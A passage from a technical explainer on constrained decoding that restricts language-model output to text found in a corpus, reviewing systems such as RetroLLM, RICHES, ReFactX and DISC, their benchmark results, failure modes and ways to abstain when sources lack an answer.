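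To find where generation went wrong, Li and colleagues scored the evidence as it was generated, using a reranker, a model that rates how relevant a text is to a question. Relevance fell sharply within the first 13 tokens when the mask allowed text from the whole corpus, but much less when it allowed only text from relevant documents. They attribute the drop to the large number of openings a large corpus allows, and to the model choosing an opening without access to the text that follows it. RetroLLM includes a remedy for each problem.

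It begins with clues, which are short key phrases that the model writes under the whole-corpus mask. For the Nobel question, they were "Nobel Prize" and "Physics". The program then looks for documents that contain the clues, and gives each document d the score

score(d) = Σᵢ wᵢ × log(1 + number of times clue i occurs in d)

The weight wᵢ is higher for clues that are rare in the corpus. A separate retrieval model, SPLADE, adds eight more words as clues and supplies its own ranking of documents, which counts twice as much as the ranking from the model's clues. The best documents in the combined ranking become the candidates.

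The model then writes its evidence under a mask that allows only text from the candidates, using each candidate's prebuilt index. This removes most of the misleading openings, possibly including the one about baseball.

Look-ahead scoring deals with the openings that remain. The program cuts out the text around each clue in the candidate documents, and the reranker scores these windows for relevance to the question. At every step, the program finds the windows that each permitted token could lead to and raises the token's logit:

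z′ᵥ = zᵥ + λ × (score of the best window that v can lead to)

Li and colleagues set λ to 100, so a difference of 0.1 between two window scores multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The reranker therefore largely decides which passage the model copies. The window score in look-ahead scoring reflects how useful the existing text is, unlike the correction hᵥ in the bridge example, which reflects how likely the model is to write something that exists.

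For the main version, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to write clues, evidence and answers in the required format, using examples they built with SPLADE, a reranker and a much larger language model. They left the middle 80% of each piece of evidence out of the training because the mask allows few choices there, and the model most needs to learn how to begin a quotation and when to end it.

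Li and colleagues then removed one part at a time. The "familiar" test sets are the three whose training questions they used for fine-tuning, and the other two are "new". All figures are percentages.

| Version | Accuracy, familiar | F1, familiar | Accuracy, new | F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.0 | 56.6 | 57.3 | 39.6 |
| Without the model's own clues | 60.6 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 38.1 |
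| Without SPLADE's extra clues | 49.6 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 35.4 |
| Without look-ahead scoring | 44.3 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 33.8 |
| No mask | 41.6 | 43.0 | 31.6 | 28.1 |
| Whole-corpus mask only | 27.2 | 28.0 | 21.8 | 20.7 |

Accuracy on the familiar sets was 14 points lower with the plain mask than with no mask. Instead of writing what it remembered, as it did without a mask, the model copied real sentences about the wrong subject and based its answer on them. On single-passage questions, the mask put the right passage first only 15.7% of the time, compared with 37.8% for BM25, a decades-old keyword method, and 56.6% for RetroLLM.

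The comparison somewhat favors the full method, which could write up to five pieces of evidence, or ten for questions that need several passages, while the plain version answered from one. Limited to one piece, RetroLLM's accuracy averages 50.7% on the familiar sets, still nearly twice the plain mask's 27.2%. The accuracy measure also looks lenient. On HotpotQA, where most questions need two passages, raising the limit from one piece of evidence to ten increased accuracy from 50.6% to 68.5%, but F1 fell from 44.2 to 42.7. That would happen if a right answer counted wherever it appeared in a longer output. F1 is therefore the safer measure, and the plain mask still comes last on it by a wide margin.

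In the ablations, accuracy on the familiar sets fell by 5 points without the model's own clues, 16 without SPLADE's, and 22 without the reranker's look-ahead scores. Most of RetroLLM's advantage comes from a retriever and a reranker, although Li and colleagues present it as a way to do without a separate retriever. They acknowledge that they still need the extra clues.

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, with an off-the-shelf Mistral 7B, averaged 53.2% accuracy and an F1 of 47.6 on the familiar sets. RetroLLM beat it on both, but only RetroLLM was fine-tuned on these tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. It's also unclear how the plain mask would do with a current model. Such a model would surely write better openings than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, but it would still choose them without knowing how the passages continue.

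### Many short strings instead of one long one

SEAL reduces its dependence on a single opening by generating many short strings from the corpus and adding up their scores for each passage that contains them. If one string doesn't match the right passage, others still can. *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026) examines how well this works for SEAL and a successor, MINDER.

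About 85% of the strings that the systems wrote were a single token, which gives little indication of the intended passage. Queries with a higher share of single tokens had worse results. Takacs and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not separate their effects. One is that multiplying probabilities makes longer strings score lower. The other is the mask. A model that would otherwise write "encephalitis" may begin with the token "enc", but if the corpus continues it only as "encode", the string stops after that one useless token.

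SEAL ranked a correct passage first for 48.6% of queries when the passage's score was spread most evenly across many strings, but for only 29.6% when one string dominated the score. This fits the idea that a single string is an unreliable basis for choosing a passage.

SEAL also ranked a correct passage first 75.0% of the time when a string it generated was the answer to the question, and 34.9% of the time otherwise. Takacs and colleagues conclude that the model often recalls the answer from training and then finds text to match it. Some of the gap must come from easy questions, where a model would do well at both recalling answers and finding passages. But if they are right, this kind of search is weakest on questions whose answers the model doesn't know, which are the ones that most need a corpus. Takacs and colleagues list false pruning among the known failures but did not measure how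 often it occurs.

### Correcting the probabilities

RetroLLM uses other models to change which openings are chosen. Several methods instead try to recover the correct conditional probabilities. The simplest is to let the model write freely and start again whenever the span isn't in the corpus. This method is exact and would take about two attempts on average for the bridge question, but with a large corpus and long spans it might never finish.

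DISC, the method Ye and colleagues propose, writes a draft under the mask and multiplies the shares of probability that the mask permitted at each step. It accepts the draft with a probability equal to that product. In the bridge example, the product is 0.1 for the ferry sentence and 1 for the sentence with the date. Multiplying these by the sentences' probabilities under the mask gives 0.06 and 0.40, which is the right ratio. After a set number of rejections, K, DISC writes K more drafts and picks one at random, favouring those with higher products.

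The best results came when a small Llama model with no fine-tuning searched for entries in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, using a list of 4.6 million permitted names.

| Method | Relevance score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.340 | 20 s |
| Prefix tree | 0.600 | 172 s |
| DISC, K = 1 | 0.640 | 20 s |
| DISC, K = 4 | 0.735 | 77 s |

DISC is faster than the prefix tree because it checks the 50 most likely tokens on the GPU. Correcting the probabilities is still slow, and raising K from 1 to 4 nearly quadrupled the time. Ye and colleagues expect DISC with K = 1 to score the same as the prefix tree, so the 0.04 gap between them suggests that some of the improvement is noise. With GENRE's fine-tuned models and its list of Wikipedia titles, DISC gained only 1 to 3 points over the prefix tree.

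DISC suits lists of short names better than passages. The expected number of drafts is proportional to 1/(1 − b), where b is again the share of free output outside the permitted set. If one free span in a thousand occurs in the corpus, an exact correction takes on the order of a thousand drafts, and stopping after four drafts brings back much of the distortion.

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects drafts while the model is still writing them. Suppose the model is writing ten drafts of the bridge answer, six starting with "It" and four with "The". After the second token, each "It" draft gets a weight of 0.1, because the mask blocked nine-tenths of its probability, and each "The" draft keeps a weight of 1. The program then draws ten new drafts from these in proportion to their weights. On average, 1.3 of the new drafts start with "It" and 8.7 with "The", which matches the correct probabilities.

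This works only if enough good drafts remain when the correction is made, so Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) add a form of look-ahead in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model, to imitate the language model. For this simpler model, they can calculate exactly how likely each token is to lead to a permitted ending. They use the result as an estimate of hᵥ to steer the drafts.

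With 16 drafts, adding look-ahead raised the share of correct function calls (structured requests to other software) from 69.7% to 71.6%. With eight drafts, it raised the share of correct database queries from 67.2% to 69.1%, but with only one draft it lowered that share from 59.8% to 56.2%. An ordinary mask made each token take 1.08 times as long as free writing, while look-ahead made it take 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the size of the imitation model. Training that model took a few hours on a GPU.

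Dang and colleagues did not test the method on a corpus. Its computation per token grows with the square of the number of transitions in the constraint, so the method could perhaps cover a few retrieved passages but not Wikipedia. For a few passages, it is easier to score whole sentences and choose among them, which avoids both the distortion and false pruning. If the mask allows only complete sentences and the passages contain forty of them, the language model can compute the probability of all forty in one batch.

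Even exact conditioning favours sentences the model was likely to write. A passage that answers the question in unusual words can still receive a lower probability than an irrelevant one in familiar words. These corrections do not address that problem, but RetroLLM's relevance score does.

### Does masking make answers worse?

In 2026, researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about constrained decoding in general. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, found that it can seriously harm performance. They tested models with a checker that lets them write only TypeScript programs with valid syntax and types. On a standard set of programming problems at a low temperature, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it. The smaller Gemma 2 2B dropped from 35.7% to 32.0%.

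The checker rejected some valid programs. For instance, it didn't allow a function to call another that appears later in the file. When a model tried to write such a call, the checker forced it into an unlikely continuation, and the model sometimes produced rambling text until it ran out of time or tokens. With a checker that accepted every valid program, constraints improved performance by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. As the checker rejected more valid programs, performance fell by as much as 97%.

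Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that masking is blamed for the effects of other changes. Earlier studies often compared free answers with answers in a strict format such as JSON, and used different prompts for the two. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same. In one test, a model reasoned freely about a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several names, and a second step extracted the answer. Masking in the second step raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six models in that comparison.

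They also prove that a mask can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if it permits that answer. The proof uses the same formula as the bridge example. The mask divides the probability of a permitted answer by numbers no greater than 1, so that probability can't fall. This is consistent with the results of Biagiola and colleagues, whose checker did harm by blocking correct programs. Both groups find that a constraint helps when it removes only wrong outputs.

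A corpus mask usually removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues' proof treats one exact string as the correct answer. In the bridge example, the probability of "The bridge opened in 1932." is 40% with or without the mask, so by that standard the mask does no harm. But "It opened in 1932." is also correct, and the model would have written it 54% of the time without the mask. Counting both wordings, the model gets the date right 94% of the time without the mask and 40% with it. Correct conditioning would raise this to 87%. Biagiola and colleagues' remedy, a complete checker, isn't available here because no corpus contains every correct way to state a fact. A mask over a short list of permitted answers, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, comes much closer to removing only wrong answers.

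The proof also assumes that the reasoning before the answer stays the same. RetroLLM writes its evidence first, so a mask that leads to the wrong passage changes what the model reads before it answers, which is how a question about physics ended with Roger Maris. If a system writes its claim before the quotation, as GopherCite does, the mask can't change the claim, but it can still attach the wrong quotation.

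The timeouts in the programming tests are less of a concern here, since a model can end a quotation at any point but has to finish a program. Biagiola and colleagues' other remedy was to fine-tune models on programs that the incomplete checker accepts. This led to 74 to 94% fewer cases where a model ran out of tokens, and it narrowed the gap with unconstrained writing. Fine-tuning a model on openings that occur in the corpus should help in the same way, though Li and colleagues did not test how much of RetroLLM's improvement came from its training.

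## Questions the corpus cannot answer in its own words

Answer coverage is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. A corpus mask lowers it when the documents don't state the right answer in a form the model can copy, or when the model never reaches the passage that does. A fix for one of these problems may not help with the other. *MissDiag* (2026) makes a similar argument about knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between named things. When facts are missing from a graph, a system's score may fall because of the missing evidence, how the system reacts to it, or how the test counts answers.

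### Four ways to lose an answer

The corpus may not contain the fact needed to answer the question. If no document gives the cost of a bridge, for example, the model has no figure to copy. Without the constraint, it could supply one from its training, but the sources wouldn't support it. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) compared question-answering systems on a complete knowledge graph and on a version that was 40% incomplete. Every method that relied on the graph did worse on the incomplete version. A method that searched the remaining facts for another route to the answer did better than one that let a language model fill the gaps.

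The answer may depend on facts in separate documents. Suppose the leaflet says that the bridge opened in 1932, and a town history says that Ada Holt was mayor from 1930 to 1935. A model can quote both and conclude in free text that Holt was mayor when the bridge opened, but it can't copy that conclusion from either document.

The corpus may contain the answer but word it in a way the model can't use. Jain and colleagues, who built RICHES, give the example of a question about D.J.'s boyfriend in the sitcom *Full House*. The Wikipedia sentence with the answer begins "The last main character added was Steve Hale" and says only afterwards that he was her boyfriend. A model that writes from left to right is unlikely to start a reply about boyfriends with those words.

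Finally, the search may miss a sentence that answers the question. When asked how many seasons of *The Bastard Executioner* there are, RICHES generated the same sentence twice, and it only identified the programme as an American historical drama. The answer was in the index, but the search did not find it.

| Why the answer is lost | Would a larger corpus help? | Would rewriting the corpus help? | Would free text help? |
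|---|---|---|---|
| Fact absent | Yes, if the new documents state it | No | Only with an unsupported answer from memory |
| Fact spread over passages | Only if a new document combines the pieces | Yes, if the rewriting merges them | Yes |
| Unusable wording | Sometimes, if another document puts it more plainly | Yes | Yes, if the passage is in the prompt |
| Missed by the search | It often makes things worse | Yes, if it gives sentences more predictable openings | Somewhat, through keywords that steer the search |

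### Comparisons, arithmetic and summaries

One worked example in the RICHES prompt is the question of whether the NBA or the NFL brings in more money. The evidence is two sentences, one giving NFL revenues as well over $10 billion a season and the other giving the NBA's as about $6 billion a year. The answer follows from the two together. Someone may have written that comparison down, but no corpus contains every comparison people might ask for. A thousand companies form 499,500 pairs, and each pair can be compared by revenue, age, staff or anything else, in any year.

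Arithmetic poses the same difficulty, because its result is usually new text. If the ferry started in 1871 and the bridge replaced it in 1932, the ferry ran for 61 years. A whole-span mask blocks "The ferry ran for 61 years" unless a document contains that sentence, however well the model can subtract. Counting is harder still, because to give the number of films a director has made, the model has to find every one and confirm that the list is complete.

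A summary of many documents describes what they have in common. "Most of the trials found no benefit" is a statement about a collection of trials, so the report of a single trial won't contain it. A verbatim summary can only select sentences from its sources. Jain and colleagues also note that RICHES can't retrieve the dozens of documents that some summaries need. In practice, all three tasks require free text, which the mask doesn't constrain.

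### How much RICHES could answer

Jain and colleagues tested RICHES on three sets of questions. Natural Questions has 3,610 questions, most of which need a single fact. HotpotQA has 7,405 that need two facts each, and MuSiQue has 2,412 that need two to four. They mainly used PaLM 2-M, with a beam size of ten and the index of propositions, and ran the same tests on the larger PaLM 2-L.

Jain and colleagues scored the answers by F1 and by support. For support, a separate model read the evidence RICHES copied, ignoring the free text, and rated from 0 to 1 whether that evidence established the answer. The table gives the average rating as a percentage.

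The baselines all used PaLM 2-M. In one, the model answered from memory and wrote its own unchecked evidence. In two others, GTR, a neural retriever with 11 billion parameters, gave it one passage and two propositions, respectively. An iterative version split each question into smaller ones and ran up to four searches.

| System | Natural Questions: F1 | Support | HotpotQA: F1 | Support | MuSiQue: F1 | Support |
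|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 41.4 | – | 39.1 | – | 18.3 | – |
| GTR, one passage | 41.9 | 48.7% | 34.9 | 19.6% | 7.2 | 17.9% |
| GTR, two propositions | 36.6 | 63.2% | 27.4 | 18.5% | 10.5 | 20.4% |
| Iterative search | 34.4 | 66.8% | 34.2 | 30.9% | 17.5 | 38.4% |
| RICHES, PaLM 2-M | 40.2 | 59.2% | 41.0 | 36.5% | 19.1 | 39.6% |
| RICHES, PaLM 2-L | 46.7 | 59.6% | 51.1 | 35.6% | 28.2 | 37.5% |

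On Natural Questions, the mask lowered F1 by about one point compared with answering from memory, but the evidence supported roughly 59% of the answers. On the harder sets, RICHES scored slightly higher than answering from memory, though its evidence supported well under half of the answers. Those questions require the model to combine facts, which it does in free text.

Jain and colleagues report that RICHES beats iterative search by 15 points of F1 on HotpotQA and 11 on MuSiQue, but gains of that size appear only when RICHES runs on PaLM 2-L and the baseline on the smaller PaLM 2-M. When both use PaLM 2-M, the gains are 6.8 and 1.6 points. The table has no score for PaLM 2-L answering from memory. On HotpotQA, RICHES had an F1 ten points higher with PaLM 2-L than with PaLM 2-M but slightly lower support, so the extra right answers may come more from the model's training than from the corpus.

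The single-search baselines were weak in two other ways. Jain and colleagues limited GTR to about as much text as RICHES copied, whereas an ordinary system would give the model five or ten passages. The baseline's prompt, unlike the RICHES prompt, also told the model to reply "Cannot answer" if the text didn't help, which could only lose points because every question on the test has an answer.

RICHES depends heavily on beam size. On Natural Questions, F1 rose from 19.3 with a beam of one to 35.8 with five and 40.2 with ten, while support rose from 26.1% to 58.7% and then 59.2%. A beam of one keeps only one partial text, so a bad opening ruins the answer, which is the most severe form of false pruning. Leaving out the free-text keywords, or letting free text take up places in the beam, lowered F1 by two to three points.

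Jain and colleagues also examined 50 failures on HotpotQA. In 52%, the index contained the right proposition but the model didn't generate it. In 40%, the proposition was either missing or couldn't be understood without more context. In the other 8%, the model found part of the evidence and made up the rest. With PaLM 2-M, better search would therefore have recovered more answers than better documents would have.

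All of these tests used Wikipedia, which the models had trained on extensively. That matters more for RICHES than for a system that puts documents in the prompt, because the model has to generate a sentence from the corpus before that sentence is in its context. The mask can still correct errors in what the model learned, as when it changed the model's answer for the number of segments in a Terry's Chocolate Orange from 32 to 20. But Jain and colleagues did not test RICHES on a corpus that was absent from the model's training data.

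### Rewriting documents into short facts

The propositions in RICHES come from *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Under its rules, a proposition must also be minimal, meaning it can't be split into smaller facts. GPT-4 rewrote 42,000 Wikipedia passages by these rules, and Chen and colleagues used the results to train a much smaller model, which rewrote the rest of the 41 million passages.

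Rewriting the corpus as propositions helps constrained decoding far more than it helps an ordinary retriever. On Natural Questions, GTR found the answer in its top five passages 66.4% of the time when it searched by sentence and 66.5% when it searched by proposition. When RICHES switched from sentences to propositions, the share of questions for which it found the right evidence on the first attempt rose from 20.6% to 33.9%. The two measures differ, and GTR's training included Natural Questions, but the contrast makes sense. A retriever compares the question with finished text, while RICHES has to generate the text and needs a sentence whose opening words it can predict from the question.

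Jain and colleagues show this with the question of who holds the world record for the most world records. In Wikipedia, the fact comes at the end of a long sentence about Ashrita Furman's achievements. With an index of sentences, the model wrote that an unnamed man has 1.7 million followers on Twitter. With propositions, it produced a sentence that starts with Furman's name and states the record. But putting page titles in front of the text lowered the hit rate from 20.6% to 19.1% for sentences and from 19.0% to 15.5% for paragraphs.

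Furman's case also shows a limit of rewriting. The proposition begins with "Ashrita Furman", so a model can start it only if it already suspects that he is the answer. Jain and colleagues point out the same problem with the proposition about Steve Hale.

Chen and colleagues checked 445 propositions by hand to find out how often the rewriting goes wrong. Six (1.3%) were not supported by the passage, and fourteen (3.1%) could not be understood on their own. At those rates, the collection's 256 million propositions would include about 3.5 million unsupported ones and 8 million without enough context, though six errors are too few for a precise estimate.

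A search can miss an answer when a fact is separated from its original context. When someone asked how many seasons *The Vampire Diaries* had, searches by title, paragraph and sentence all found the right passage. Only the search by proposition failed, apparently because the rewritten fact began with "The series" instead of the programme's name.

Rewriting can also separate the facts needed to answer a question. For the question about the girl in the "21 Guns" video, the answer was Lisa Stelly. One Wikipedia sentence described the video and gave her name in brackets after the name of her character, Gloria. The rewriting split this sentence into a proposition that mentions Gloria but not the song, and another that contains only the fact that Lisa Stelly plays Gloria. Jain and colleagues suggest keeping such facts together in a longer proposition, which conflicts with the rule that a proposition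 should be as small as possible.

Some apparent errors come from the test. Jain and colleagues list "D. J. Smith is the head coach of the Ottawa Senators" as an incorrect proposition. But Smith held that job in October 2021, the date of the Wikipedia copy that Chen and colleagues rewrote, so the test's expected answer was probably out of date.

### 800 million facts from Wikidata

A database is easier to rewrite than prose because its facts are already separate. In *ReFactX*, Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues turned Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, into 800 million lines such as "<Danny Boyle> <date of birth> <1956-10-20>". A program fills in the names, so no language model can garble a fact at this stage. Some context is still lost, because they used a version of Wikidata without qualifiers, the notes that record, for instance, when a statement was true. A footballer's former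 club can therefore look the same as his current one.

The model reasons in free text and writes "Fact:" when it needs information. This marker turns on a mask based on a prefix tree, which stays on until the fact is complete. To find out when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model first copies the fact that names Danny Boyle and then the one that gives his birth date. The tree also counts the unused facts below each branch, and the mask blocks a branch when its count reaches zero. This prevents repetitions like the one about *The Bastard Executioner*.

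The tree takes up 95 GB on disk. In a test with a small model, the mask increased the time for 4,000 tokens from 300.1 to 303.9 seconds, or about one millisecond per token. This is an increase of only 1.3%, partly because the model itself took 75 milliseconds per token on an old graphics chip.

Pozzi and colleagues tested samples of 200 questions from each of three public sets. They added 278 questions about roughly 10,000 private facts from Italy's central bank, which no model is likely to have seen. The same models also answered with the same prompt but no mask, so that they wrote their "facts" from memory. A language model judged the answers. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the share answered calculated by dividing the other two figures:

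| Questions | Method | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those answered | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Memory | 18.3% | 23.1% | 79% |
| Central bank | ReFactX | 42.8% | 50.0% | 86% |
| Mintaka | Memory | 82.0% | 83.7% | 98% |
| Mintaka | ReFactX | 56.0% | 91.8% | 61% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Memory | 56.5% | 61.4% | 92% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | ReFactX | 81.0% | 93.6% | 87% |
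| WebQSP | Memory | 80.5% | 82.1% | 98% |
| WebQSP | ReFactX | 63.5% | 85.2% | 75% |

The loss of right answers is clearest on Mintaka. Answering from memory, the model got 164 of the 200 questions right and 32 wrong. With ReFactX it got 112 right and 10 wrong, and gave no answer to the other 78. The mask and its rules therefore led to 22 fewer wrong answers but also 52 fewer right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model knew less to begin with, ReFactX led to more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

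The central bank results fill part of the gap that RICHES left by showing that a model can find facts under a mask without having seen them in training. But half of the answers were still wrong, and Pozzi and colleagues did not compare ReFactX with ordinary retrieval on these questions. The collection has only 10,000 short facts, so all of it could fit in the prompt of many current models.

Counting was the weakest point. On the bank data, the two largest models got fewer than 10% of count questions right. On Mintaka, Llama correctly answered 74% of the questions that join several facts but only 14% of those about which item was largest, oldest or most frequent, though there were only about twenty questions of each type. Pozzi and colleagues suggest using a database query language for such questions, because it can count and sort. An earlier system that let GPT-4 search Wikipedia and query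 Wikidata correctly answered 95.9% of its own sample of Mintaka questions.

The order of words within a fact also matters. The line about *Slumdog Millionaire* starts with the film, so a model can use it to find the film's director, but to find the director's films it would have to guess their titles. For the bank data, Pozzi and colleagues stored each fact in both directions, which solves this but makes the index larger.

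### Searching court judgments

In a specialised corpus, starting a search with the words that usually open a sentence can lead to the wrong documents. Korean criminal judgments, for example, often begin their description of an offence with the date and place. If a model searching for similar cases also starts with a date, the mask limits it to judgments that mention that date, even though sharing a date doesn't make the crimes similar.

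Kim, Lee and Hwang (*LegalSearchLM*, 2025) trained a search model to begin with legally important words. A language model first extracted the facts in each judgment that could affect the verdict and phrased them so that an informative word came first. The search model then learned to produce these phrases from the judgment itself, so no lawyer had to mark which cases were similar. During a search, a mask restricts the model to phrases found in a collection of 1.2 million judgments, and it returns the cases that contain the phrases it generates.

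On average, 68% of its top five results concerned the same offence as the case in question. SAILER, a retriever built for law, reached 62%, and BM25, the keyword method, reached 51%. KELLER, which uses more computation per case to reorder results, did slightly better at 70%. On a stricter test, where cases also had to match in details such as the severity of the harm, the lead over BM25 almost disappeared (35% against 34%).

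The choice of phrases mattered more than the range of the training data. A version trained only on sexual offences, then tested on embezzlement, traffic and employment cases, beat one trained on randomly chosen passages about every type of crime by about 16%. This supports the idea that learning good openings reduces the mask's errors, although the two versions' passages also differed in subject.

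LegalSearchLM only has to find the right cases, and the lawyer compares and summarises them. It therefore avoids most of the losses described above.

### Answers from a list of standard names

A list of names is an extreme form of rewriting, in which each entry is a complete answer. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) used such lists to measure how much models know from training. Tests often mark a right answer wrong because it uses a different name from the expected one. To prevent this, the mask allows the model to write only standard names, taken from Wikipedia titles.

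On 19,137 questions, the mask raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3 to 46.0. Some of the gain comes from how the test scores answers. Without the mask, the model answered that the Washington Square Arch is made of marble, which is true, but the expected answer was "Tuckahoe marble". Other answers changed in substance. For example, when asked for the language of an Indian television series, the model answered Punjabi without the mask and Hindi, the expected answer, with it.

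The length of the list made a large difference. With all 3.6 million names permitted, the same model scored only 35.8, so about three-quarters of its improvement came from shortening the list. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 20.8 to 29.1 with the full list and to 33.0 with the short one. The short lists contained only answers of the right kind, such as awards for a question about awards. El Hamdani and colleagues could always select the right list because they had generated each question from a known type of fact, but an ordinary user's question doesn't come labelled with its type.

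With the list in the prompt and no mask, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.5, almost the same as with the mask. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 4.3 without the mask and 14.6 with it. The comparison may not be fair, because the prompt test used a subset of the questions but the masked scores are identical to those for the full set. If it holds, the mask is mainly useful for small models that don't follow the list reliably.

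Even with the short lists, only about half of the names the 70-billion-parameter model gave were right. The method requires at least one name per question, so a model that can't produce the right answer still has to give a name.

### When nothing in the corpus fits

Suppose a mask permits only the two complete sentences of a leaflet, "The bridge opened in 1932." and "It replaced a ferry.", and someone asks what the bridge cost. Without the mask, the model has a 0.998 probability of replying that the leaflet doesn't give the cost, 0.0015 of writing the sentence about the opening, and 0.0005 of writing the one about the ferry. A mask with no option to decline removes the first reply and divides the other two probabilities by their sum. The system then answers that the bridge opened in 1932 three times out of four, and otherwise that it replaced a ferry. The output doesn't show that the model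 gave these two replies a combined chance of one in 500.

A designer can let the model decline to answer by allowing an empty span, by letting it refuse in free text, or by adding a refusal to the permitted strings. CHyD, the bracket-quoting system, uses free text, and its prompt tells the model to write "No answer" if the passages don't contain one. Signé and colleagues tested this on their aviation questions, 24.6% of which have no answer in the text.

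They report F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.92 for CHyD and describe the models' ability to abstain as strong. But these scores treat the answerable questions as the ones to detect, and a system that never declined would score 0.86. The share of unanswerable questions that the models actually declined is more informative, and it can be worked out from the published accuracy and recall:

| Model | One passage, no mask | One passage, CHyD | Five passages, no mask | Five passages, CHyD |
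|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 58% | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 41% | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 56% | 55% | 50% | 51% |

The mask had almost no effect on how often two of the models declined to answer, and it made Mistral-Nemo decline less often. All three answered a large share of the questions they should have declined, especially when there were distractors. With CHyD, the bracketed text in those answers was nearly always a real quotation, which makes a baseless answer look well founded.

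Adding a refusal to the permitted strings doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a request and ten software tools, and asked them to name the right tool or write "None". The mask permitted the ten names and "None". Compared with unconstrained decoding, the mask significantly reduced the share of correct refusals in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and significantly raised that share in none of them.

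Part of the loss came from limiting answers to one line, so Lee also tested that limit without the mask. For the smallest model in English, adding the mask to one-line answers cut correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5% and raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%. In Korean, correct refusals rose from 44.0% to 63.5%, mostly because the mask turned unreadable output into a clear "None". For the largest model (4 billion parameters), correct refusals fell from 57.0% to 48.2% in English and hardly changed in Korean.

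A likely reason for the English losses is that people and models word refusals in many ways. Suppose a model gives "No suitable tool" a probability of 0.40, the weather tool 0.35 and "None" 0.25. Without a mask, greedy decoding picks "No suitable tool". The mask removes that answer, which raises the weather tool to 0.58 and "None" to 0.42, so the model calls the weather tool. This is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues that a mask never makes a permitted answer less likely, because the probability of "None" rose but stayed below the weather tool's.

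The amount of probability that the mask removes could serve as a warning. In Lee's tests, this amount was unrelated to the harm to an answer when it was below about 0.48, but above that level it predicted the harm well. A program could record the amount at the start of each span and decline to answer when it is high. The threshold would need testing for each corpus, because a mask over prose also removes a lot of probability when the model merely prefers a different wording.

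Instructions about missing evidence also need care. Under the ReFactX prompt, the model should reply "I don't know" if it finds no supporting facts, but if the question is whether an event happened, it may assume that the event didn't. That would be reasonable for a complete register, such as a bank's list of its own transactions. But Wikidata omits many real events, and a model that made this assumption about one of them would confidently and wrongly answer "no".

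## Other ways to keep answers within the sources

A corpus mask restricts which tokens the model can choose as it writes a sentence. Other methods check the completed answer, influence the wording without forbidding any token, or have the model select from finished text.

### Copying by position

A program can ensure a verbatim match without changing the model's probabilities. Given the question and a passage, the model returns only positions, such as "characters 120 to 146", and ordinary code copies the text between them. The small DistilBERT model that beat every language model on CHyD's aviation questions works this way. Even a closed model can select text like this if a program numbers the sentences in the passage and prompts the model for the numbers of the relevant ones.

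The model reads the whole passage before choosing, so it doesn't commit to a passage based on a promising first word, and there is no false pruning. However, it can only choose from passages that a separate retriever has found.

ACL-Verbatim, the system by Recski and colleagues, covers about 114,000 papers on language processing. A retriever returns five passages for each query. A classifier with 150 million parameters then reads each passage with the query and estimates the probability that each token belongs to the evidence. Code keeps the tokens that score above 0.2, joins stretches that are at most 20 characters apart, and drops very short ones. The classifier learned from about 21,000 query-passage pairs that a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, had marked.

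The test paired each of 20 queries with five passages. Recski and colleagues marked the relevant words by hand and found none in 53 of the 100 pairs. In the table, precision is the share of extracted words that they had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the system extracted.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 150 million parameters | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 |
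| GLM-5, the best large model | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, the classifier's teacher | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select more text | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 |

These scores measure the choice of text, not the accuracy of the copying, so an exact copy of an irrelevant sentence scores nothing. With only 20 queries, the classifier's five-point lead over GLM-5 could be due to chance. Recski and colleagues also did not measure how well the annotators agreed.

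The classifier's higher precision comes partly from extracting nothing when a passage doesn't answer the query. It left 60 of the 100 passages unmarked, while Mistral left only 35. For a query about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection, the retriever returned a passage that gave many statistics about a hate speech dataset but never mentioned downsampling. The classifier correctly extracted nothing, but several other models extracted irrelevant text.

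The scores also don't account for retrieval errors. Recski and colleagues generated one query from a 1991 paper on parsing, but none of the five retrieved passages came from that paper. The copied text matches the converted version of each paper, but the conversion program had dropped figures and some formulas.

A less exact method is to ask a model to write out the passage and then check the copy. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built at Bloomberg that does this. Code calculates what share of each copied passage's five-word sequences occur in the cited document. It keeps the whole passage if the share is above 70%, and otherwise keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, the code searches the other retrieved documents and corrects the citation if it finds the text, or drops the passage if it doesn't. A second model call then writes the answer from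 the remaining passages.

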